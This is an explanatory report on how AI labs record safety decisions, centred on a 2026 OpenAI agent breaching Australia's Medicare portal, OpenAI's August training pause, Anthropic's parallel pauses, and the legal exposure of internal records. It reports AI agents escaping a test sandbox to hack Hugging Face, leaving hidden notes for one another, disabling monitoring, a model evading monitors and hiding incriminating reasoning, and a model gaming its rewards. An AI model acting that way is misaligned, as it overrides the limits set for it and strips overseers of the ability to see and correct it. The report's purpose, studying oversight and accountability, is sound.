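In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the agent to find government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The company found the breach in August, while reviewing old runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for the company's response. According to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), the activity also involved websites and systems linked to three other health and crime statistics bodies.

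The Australian government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament on November 23. The table combines the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents, with statements by ministers and the company. Dates are in Australian time.

| When | What happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Why neither OpenAI nor Australia's security agencies noticed |
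| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | When a person first saw it, and how serious they thought it was |
| August 12 to September 10 | Nothing in the published chronology | Who at OpenAI knew, who decided when to tell Australia, and why |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Who chose that address |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily sweep | None apparent |
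| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | None apparent |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the main cyber security and AI safety officials learn of the breach | None apparent |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | What OpenAI could have told them sooner |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | None apparent |

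Sources differ even on the date of the break-in. OpenAI and Albanese have used June 18, the date in California at the time. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave July 18, presumably by mistake. A log should give the time zone with every entry.

OpenAI's first known record of the breach came 54 days after it happened. The email followed 29 days later, and the message took 9 more days to reach the prime minister's office. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese's complaint that the company had taken "way too long". Australia's part of the delay is easy to study because officials' emails show the minute at which somebody opened the message. For OpenAI's longer part, the only known dates are the latest on which it could have learned of the breach and the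 date of the email.

The wording of the notice may also have slowed the response. OpenAI wrote to the agency about a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher reporting a flaw would, though it did explain that an OpenAI model had used the vulnerability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that staff checked the inbox only once a day. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on September 22.

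OpenAI's findings may also have changed. In the email, its security team wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials (passwords or keys). EconoTimes reported in October that, according to OpenAI, the model had obtained some. If both are right, OpenAI learned this after sending the email, and a dated log entry would show when.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). This suggests that staff had been waiting until they knew more. Waiting may have seemed sensible in mid-August, when the team was searching billions of runs and couldn't yet tell how many other governments it would have to call. The delay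 could also have been an oversight that somebody later described as caution. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", which was easier to say because the breach had happened to a competitor.

OpenAI has since promised immediate notification and regular updates. It should also set an internal deadline that runs from when somebody first records an incident affecting an outsider. With a two-day deadline, by August 14 a named person would have had to either call Canberra or write down why they were not calling yet.

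## A worked example: OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important training while its security team was searching old runs for breaches like the one in Australia. It published three accounts of the decision within 25 days. That makes the pause one of the better documented safety decisions by a frontier lab, but a researcher would still struggle to work out who decided what, when and why.

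In July, the month before the pause, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure of the attack to July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. For months before the attack, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about.

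Astra, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, was announced on August 2 along with ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

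### What happened, and when somebody recorded it

The table lists the date of each event separately from the date of the public record describing it. Most entries rely on posts OpenAI published on August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3. The conference remark comes from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks.

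| When it happened | What happened | Date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 21 |
| Right after the attack | OpenAI stops running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarts the work piece by piece | August 18 |
| No dates given | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | August 18 |
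| No date given | OpenAI puts its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | August 18 |
| Week of August 3 | Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff says at a security conference that the company is "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" | August 7 |
| Night of August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra | August 7 |
| By August 7 | OpenAI pauses Astra work that does not meet its new security requirements | August 7 |
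| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run | September 1 |
| By September 1 | OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold | September 1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | September 3 |

"The pause" was therefore at least four separate stops. Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. But METR found that the company had already paused several evaluations in early July, so whether it was the first depends on what counts as such a pause.

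OpenAI has not said when the two-week pause began. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 inferred in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026) that it started at least two weeks before OpenAI's August 18 post. That post described the pause in the past tense. If the pause lasted fourteen days and had ended by then, it began no later than August 4, two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the conclusion could not have caused the pause, although early test results might have contributed to it.

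The September 1 post leaves the pause's start date unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which could mean the two weeks immediately after the attack or any two weeks later in the summer. If it means the former, the pause ended before the night of August 6, and the Astra finding had nothing to do with it. A researcher studying whether OpenAI's capability threshold caused the pause needs the start date most, and OpenAI could have recorded it in one line.

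### How the account moved in eleven days

On August 7 OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion "last night". In a second post, on August 18, it dated the determination to August 7. The difference is probably trivial. The meeting may have run past midnight, or whoever drafted the second post may have used the date of the first. But staff may also have reached a view in the evening and an executive may have approved it in the morning. In that case there were two decisions, with a night in between to reconsider, and a researcher would want to know about both.

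The stated reasons for the pause changed more than the stated date. The August 7 post mentions the Hugging Face attack only to explain that Astra took no part in it. In the August 18 post, OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments that had added urgency to its work on safeguards. The same day, Forlini reports, the company told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored the urgency. Two weeks later, OpenAI linked the training pause directly to the attack.

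All of these statements can be true. The first post was about one model's abilities, so there was little reason to discuss an incident that involved other models. The remark to journalists was about the safeguards, some of which OpenAI may have planned before July and then built faster. A company can also stop training because of an attack and use the time to prepare for a stronger model. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each development contributed to the pause, and by now the people who were there may not remember reliably.

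Sam Altman gave a further reason in a post on X, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He also told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Axios took the post as a sign that Astra was misaligned, but the sentence it quotes does not mention Astra, and on September 1 OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Altman may have meant other models, or an earlier version of Astra that further training improved. Park notes that Altman had already told a podcast audience on July 28, before the Astra finding, that OpenAI might need to pace AI development.

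Forlini's article of August 18 also describes the risk as more certain than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote on August 7 and August 18 only that Astra might have Critical ability. The article says the company determined that Astra "presented" a Critical risk, and that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at that point. The published policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and a lab could meet that requirement by adding safeguards while training continued. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's leaders thought they had to stop or chose to.

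OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold, so the stronger version turned out to be right about the model. The August 7 post is good evidence that the company did not know this on August 6, or at least wasn't ready to say so, though it is easy to believe in hindsight that it knew.

### What the public record lacks

OpenAI's posts on the pause do not name who made the decision. They list the company as the author and attribute every action to "we". Under OpenAI's stated process, its Safety Advisory Group gives advice, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them, but OpenAI has not said whether it followed those steps on the night of August 6.

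A reorganisation makes the question harder for outsiders to answer. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. On August 18 OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

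The two sides mostly agree on the arrangement but disagree on what to call it. As TNW points out, the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and placing risk assessors beside the engineers may have helped them spot Astra's abilities sooner. But a reader of the framework can't assume that the people who assessed Astra in August held the same positions as those who had assessed its predecessors, so a record would need to give the assessors' names as well as their positions.

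OpenAI has also not listed the options it considered. It could have delayed only the release, stopped all work on Astra, or continued training while it moved each project to safer systems. The company wrote that the new security work had incurred "great cost and delays", and that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Readers can't tell from this how much money, time or computing power the alternatives would have required.

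The posts contain no forecasts. They could have included, for example, the probability that OpenAI would conclude within a month that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, that the largest run would restart before September, and that the public would be able to use Astra by the end of September. The answer to each question was yes, and all three answers were publicly known by September 3. If five people had written down their probabilities on August 6, OpenAI would have learned something about their judgment in four weeks.

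There is no published dissent either. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also cites an unnamed source who said the attack had started a broader shift in thinking at the labs. This is second-hand evidence of worry, and neither person said that anyone had opposed the pause or wanted a longer one.

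OpenAI came closest to filling the last gap, the conditions for resuming. On August 18 it wrote that it would use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. After the restart, it said it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not publish them.

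One test might have served as a condition for resuming training. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried in 56% of runs with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never tried. OpenAI did not say whether it had these results by August 28 or what result would have kept training on hold.

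OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, raises a new question about the restart. It disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI had paused training partly to build better monitoring, much of it based on reading that reasoning.

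The published documents don't show whether the people who restarted the large run already knew this or learned it between August 28 and September 3. If they already knew, they judged the remaining monitoring good enough, and they may have been right, since the evasion occurred when testers pushed the model to evade, and Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. If they learned it later, they restarted the run without knowing an important fact.

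### Anthropic's report of the same month

On August 14, between OpenAI's first two posts, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat stronger than its best released model. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and was not slowing development broadly. It said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

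Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios described the two leading labs as publicly diverging. The labs differed less than they appeared to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Most of the training had resumed by then, so a pause of several weeks must have begun by about August 10. Some of Anthropic's training was therefore almost certainly on hold when it published the report.

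Here too there are innocent explanations. The report covers the period up to July 15, and Anthropic found its incidents later that month. The report's argument was about whether the growing abilities of Anthropic's models required a pause, whereas Anthropic told Axios that it had paused the environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest run, and Anthropic has announced nothing comparable. But the cut-off date can't be the whole explanation, because the report includes at least one discovery made after July 15, that Anthropic had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to filter out.

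Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a much fuller record of reasons than OpenAI's posts. It sets out its case on misalignment in eight claims, most with supporting arguments, and includes a section on the case's limitations. It also prints a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close and mostly favourable reading, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company gave numerical probabilities for parts of its argument about biological weapons, such as a 1% to 10% chance that a well-resourced attempt to make something much worse than Covid would succeed. On misalignment, it relied on phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". Mowshowitz also points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not.

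The August 31 post describes two earlier decisions that any archive of pauses should include. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and restored those only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it could return. OpenAI's account lacks resumption conditions of this kind, although Anthropic hasn't published its criteria.

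Anthropic's account of its incidents also changed. It reported three on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth from January that their first search had missed, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Any file on a decision made in early August should therefore list three incidents, because those were the ones the decision-makers knew about.

### The four methods side by side

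The table applies each method to OpenAI's decision of August 6. The staff hours are estimates that assume five deciders, three people writing the registration, a one-hour meeting and six interviews of 50 minutes each.

| | Pre-registration | Decision journals | Minutes | Oral history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | July, before the tests of Astra | Evening of August 6, before any discussion | During the meeting, with corrections within three days | August 7 or 8, and again months later |
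| What it would have captured | Which results would mean "cannot rule out", and what OpenAI would then stop | Each person's probability that Astra was Critical, and their private reasons | Who decided, the options, the votes, the objections and the restart conditions | How much the Hugging Face attack mattered to each person, and what they left unsaid |
| What it would miss | Whatever nobody foresaw, possibly including the attack | What people told one another, and the views of anyone without a form | Doubts that nobody voiced, and agreements made beforehand | Exact times and numbers |
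| Staff hours (estimates) | 8 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 per round, plus about 20 for the interviewers |
| Legal exposure | Medium: an opponent can easily show that the lab broke its own rule | High: the entries are candid and personal | Medium: the wording is careful, but it speaks for the company | High: the recordings are long and candid, and a court can demand them from an archive |
| How people could game it | Run the tests first, or register several versions | Write a high number as insurance against blame | Settle the matter by phone before the meeting | Agree on a story before the interviewer arrives |

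Minutes would have filled the most gaps, because OpenAI's posts lack the names, options, objections and conditions that a competent secretary writes down. Minutes would not show whether each person took "cannot rule out" to mean 10% or 80%, but the private forms would, with less work than any other method.

The methods are also harder to game when used together. Someone who writes 80% on a form to protect themselves, then votes to continue training, creates two documents that contradict each other. An interviewer who questions a third person the next day may also learn of a phone call missing from the minutes. But combining the methods increases legal exposure, because each extra document gives an opponent more to quote. That matters here because California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that November.

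### A record for one night

A lab that finds a problem on a Thursday evening can't hold a week of interviews before it acts. It can still do the following, for about four hours of staff time by the same kind of estimate:

1. Before the call, each decider sends the secretary two probabilities: that the model will prove to have crossed the threshold, and that the paused work will restart within 30 days.
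2. During the call, somebody who is not a decider notes who decides and at what time, which test results they have seen, which options they reject, and any objection in the objector's own words.
3. Before the call ends, the deciders agree on what would let the work restart, who will check it, and when they will next review the pause.
4. An engineer copies the test results and machine logs into the file.
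5. Within two days, an outside interviewer talks for half an hour each to the two people whose probabilities were furthest apart.

The third step is to pre-register a condition for restarting training, since the evidence for that decision doesn't exist yet. It is too late that night to pre-register a rule for stopping, because everyone has seen the results. The lab might require that 200 attempts to break out of the new test environment all fail and that monitors cover every run for seven days. It could then make a hash commitment to the file and publish the hash with its announcement in the morning. If the company later described its reasons differently, it could reveal the file to show that the change was innocent.

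If people have time for only one step, it should be the first, because nobody can recover the probabilities once the answer is known. An investigator can often find the names and times later in calendars, phone records and logs.

### A record for a planned release

Staff usually know about a release weeks ahead, so the lab can use all four methods. About a month before the launch, it registers the final tests and the results that would delay the release. It then uses private forms, minutes and two rounds of interviews, as in the invented release described earlier. The whole process takes about 25 staff hours.

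The release of Astra shows why the registration is worth the eight hours it takes. OpenAI reported that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but roughly one request in twelve still got through. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI had decided beforehand that 90% was enough, had hoped for 99%, or had set no target.

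If a pause came before the release, the people deciding on the launch should receive the file on the pause. They can then check whether the lab met its conditions for resuming, and the secretary can record any conditions the lab dropped. For Astra, they would also have learned from the file which worries from the night of August 6 were still unresolved on September 3.

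## Courts, secrecy and access

A file on the August pause would also have interested the state of California, which sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. In the invented release, the most useful line for a researcher may be the head of safeguards' private estimate of a 30% chance of serious misuse, but an opposing lawyer would read the same line to a jury. Lawyers who defend companies therefore tend to advise staff to write less. In 2023 the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers, published a guide to avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". Business groups have since cited the guide to a court in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*.

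A lab can reduce this exposure, but under current US law it can't remove it.

### What a court can demand

Discovery in a US civil case covers any document that is relevant to the dispute, proportionate to what is at stake and not privileged. This includes documents their writers never meant to be official, such as Brockman's journal, which became evidence. Government investigators can also subpoena documents before suing anyone.

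A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting documents that bear on it, even if its usual policy is to delete them. In the summer of 2026, fifteen state attorneys general made it clear that this duty applied to OpenAI. They demanded that it immediately preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that they also wanted any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself". Such a demand helps historians by stopping routine deletion, but the duty ends with the dispute. The lab may then delete the records unless it has already promised a copy to an archive.

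Lawyer-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications it had with its lawyers to get legal advice. It protects the communication but not the facts in it, so an engineer can't hide a failed test by emailing the result to a lawyer. A related rule gives some protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

Companies often claim privilege over more than this. Edelman, a critic of Google, reports in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, a collection of judges' remarks, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to review 300 of its privilege claims again. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a culture of abuse and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv",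 short for attorney-client privilege (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

Judges also consider whether the lawyer was giving legal or business advice. A former Meta researcher was due to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided over Musk's trial, would not rule out the testimony in advance. According to the Daily Journal, she said she would not enforce a privilege claim where "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told him to change things.

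Courts have reached different conclusions about other advice from Meta's lawyers. A judge in the District of Columbia found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "button up" their work to limit the company's liability. She ruled that the messages fell under the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to commit a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. On July 16, 2026, an appeals court declined to overturn the ruling, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge had held that messages in which lawyers urged Meta to alter a slide deck were privileged, but still ordered the company to produce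 additional versions of the deck (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026)). Anyone who compares them may be able to see what changed without reading the advice.

Legal editing can also affect the decision itself. At a trial in August 2026, state lawyers revealed that in-house counsel had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce the "litigation exposure risk" of Instagram's chief executive. He replied, "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*. If nobody gave him the missing data in another form, in-house counsel changed both the evidence he had when making decisions and the record of that evidence.

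### Why a privileged record is hard to study

A lab could ask its lawyers to commission every decision record as legal advice. Legal privilege might then keep some of the records out of court, though a judge could well decide that a form about whether to release a model is a business document rather than legal advice. Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually ends the privilege, and deliberately revealing one can oblige the lab to reveal others on the same subject. The lab's lawyers would therefore have good reason to refuse every request from university researchers. The privilege doesn't expire, so the lab could still refuse historians decades later.

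A company can also lose the privilege without showing anyone the document. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement want to know why it deleted two datasets of pirated books. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails, most of which she found were not legal advice (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). OpenAI had first said it deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them, then withdrew that explanation. In November Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege over the reasons, though she did not find that the crime-fraud exception applied (the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, said the company's changing position was "not a good look", but that the messages might be privileged after all (Bloomberg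 Law, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*, 2026).

A lab that expects to defend a decision by explaining its reasons should assume it may have to produce documents about those reasons.

### Who is asking for the labs' files

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). An escalation log would be direct evidence on that claim, and would also record warnings that managers handled well.

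In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits over ChatGPT's safety. Some of them also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would work with the states on policy. The amounts at stake can be very large, as in the $18 billion settlement over children's safety that Meta had recently agreed to (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

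The same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and individuals at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

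California's November 16 suit against OpenAI shows how a lab's own records can be used against it. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may use different definitions or cover different dates. But a company that had never counted its incidents would have had no gap to explain, so the suit could discourage other labs from keeping such records.

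Attorney General Rob Bonta also relied on what OpenAI had chosen to publish, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A record of a careful process can also help a defendant. OpenAI cited the same kind of reports as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort" and answered that the suit singled it out over a challenge facing every major lab (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

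### Messages that delete themselves

Some companies avoid keeping records by using chats that disappear. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC updated their standard preservation letters and demands to cover such tools explicitly. A Justice Department official warned that failing to produce the messages "may result in obstruction of justice charges" (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations*).

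For years, Google let many internal chats disappear after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them. In a case brought by the game company Epic, Judge James Donato told jurors in 2023 that they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had monopolised internet search. He devoted three of his 286 pages to the request for sanctions, PYMNTS reported. He imposed none, but criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in 2025 that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", but decided that sanctions were unnecessary because the government had won anyway (Bloomberg Law's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

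A cynical executive could conclude from these rulings that deleting chats is often worth the risk. Under the federal rules, courts can impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic records only with proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, which is hard to prove when deletion was automatic.

AI companies now accuse one another of destroying evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI alleged that Musk's company xAI had told staff to use auto-deleting messages while xAI was planning to sue (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight*, 2026). In August, Apple alleged that OpenAI was destroying evidence in a trade secrets case (Welch, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*, 2026). Both claims come from opponents in lawsuits. A lab can still delete records on a regular schedule, as long as it first copies anything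 that belongs in a decision record and suspends deletion when it expects a dispute.

### Protections in other fields

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is the closest US model for protecting a lab's candid records. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a listed patient safety organisation, and the analysis is then privileged in federal and state courts. Approved researchers can still study it. The medical record of what happened to the patient stays open to discovery, and a judge can release protected material in a criminal case after reading it privately. In 2019 federal inspectors found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. This doesn't show that patients became safer.

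The act's separation of facts from analysis would suit a lab well. Test results would stay open to courts, while private estimates and interviews could go to a protected body. But the act covers only health care. In 2017 Florida's supreme court also held that a hospital could not use it to withhold incident reports that state law required. A version for AI would probably not protect the incident reports that California requires from labs either.

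Cockpit voice recordings have a different kind of protection. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from publishing the audio, though the board releases the relevant parts of a transcript. A party to a lawsuit can get more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then restrict how the party uses it. The same rules would work for recorded release meetings, but they rely on a public investigator taking custody of the recording, and AI has no equivalent body.

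Federal certificates of confidentiality protect people who take part in sensitive health-related research. Since a 2016 law strengthened them, a researcher who holds one may not hand over identifying information in any legal proceeding without the participant's consent. A study of stress and judgment among a lab's staff might qualify, but a historical archive of named executives probably would not, because the certificates are meant for health research and federal rules on research with human participants generally exclude oral history. A certificate also wouldn't cover copies the lab kept.

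OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are incorporated in Delaware, which in March 2025 narrowed the records that shareholders can demand to inspect before they sue. Shareholders can normally see formal records, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received, but not executives' emails or private notes. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A lab therefore has a legal reason to keep good minutes, because they make it harder for shareholders to obtain the emails. The change does not limit regulators' subpoenas or discovery once a suit has begun.

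None of these laws covers a lab's decision record as a whole, and a lab can't create a privilege by contract. A state legislature could protect the records in that state's courts, but federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims, so reliable protection would need an act of Congress.

### The Boston College tapes

Without such a law, a court can order the release of sealed interviews. Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project recorded more than 40 former members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed the republicans. The speakers signed an agreement that their tapes would stay closed until they died, unless they gave written permission. Moloney's contract with the college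 promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the speakers' agreement left out that condition.

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on the interviews with two men who had since died. One of them, Brendan Hughes, accused the politician Gerry Adams of ordering the killing of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. Adams has always denied it. Readers now knew that the archive held evidence about an unsolved murder.

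British authorities asked for help under a treaty, and in May 2011 US prosecutors subpoenaed the interviews with Hughes and with Dolours Price, a former IRA member who was still alive. The college gave them Hughes's. In August the prosecutors demanded everything in the archive about McConville's death. A federal judge in Boston refused to cancel the subpoenas, read the transcripts himself and ordered the college to hand over Price's interviews and 85 others.

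Moloney and McIntyre brought their own challenge to the subpoenas and lost on appeal in July 2012. The appeals court relied on a 1972 Supreme Court decision that a promise of secrecy to a source did not entitle reporters to withhold evidence from a criminal investigation, and it saw no reason to treat academics better. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The college did appeal over the 85 interviews, and in May 2013 the appeals court cut the number to 11 because the rest were not relevant enough, not because the speakers had been promised secrecy.

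In 2014 police arrested Adams, questioned him for four days and released him. Prosecutors later decided not to charge him, but they did charge another veteran republican, Ivor Bell. In 2019 the judge in Bell's case refused to admit the tapes as evidence and directed the jury to clear him. He reasoned that speakers who expected secrecy until death were free to lie and blame others as well as to tell the truth. By then the college had offered to return the recordings to speakers who wanted them back, which could leave historians without them.

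An archive that interviews a lab's staff should therefore state the legal limits of confidentiality in plain words on the form the speaker signs, and have a lawyer explain them before recording starts. It should agree beforehand who will pay to fight a subpoena and how far they will appeal, since the college's appeal kept most of the 85 interviews from investigators. It should not publish anything from one sealed interview while other speakers still rely on theirs staying sealed. The judge's comment about lying applies to researchers as well as juries, and is another reason to compare interviews with forms and logs.

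### Four ways to give researchers access

A lab can combine several ways of opening its records. The table gives the main strength and weakness of each.

| Design | Who gets in, and when | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embargo | Any researcher, after a set number of years | The lab can't keep postponing access | Nobody outside learns anything until then |
| Independent archive | Whoever the deposit agreement allows | The lab can't alter or destroy the file | Litigants can subpoena the archive, and depositing legal advice may end its privilege |
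| Release on a trigger | Investigators, after a defined event such as a serious incident | Access comes when the public most needs it | It opens mostly the files on failures |
| Secure facility | Approved researchers, soon after the decision | Study can start without copies leaving | The host decides what to put inside |

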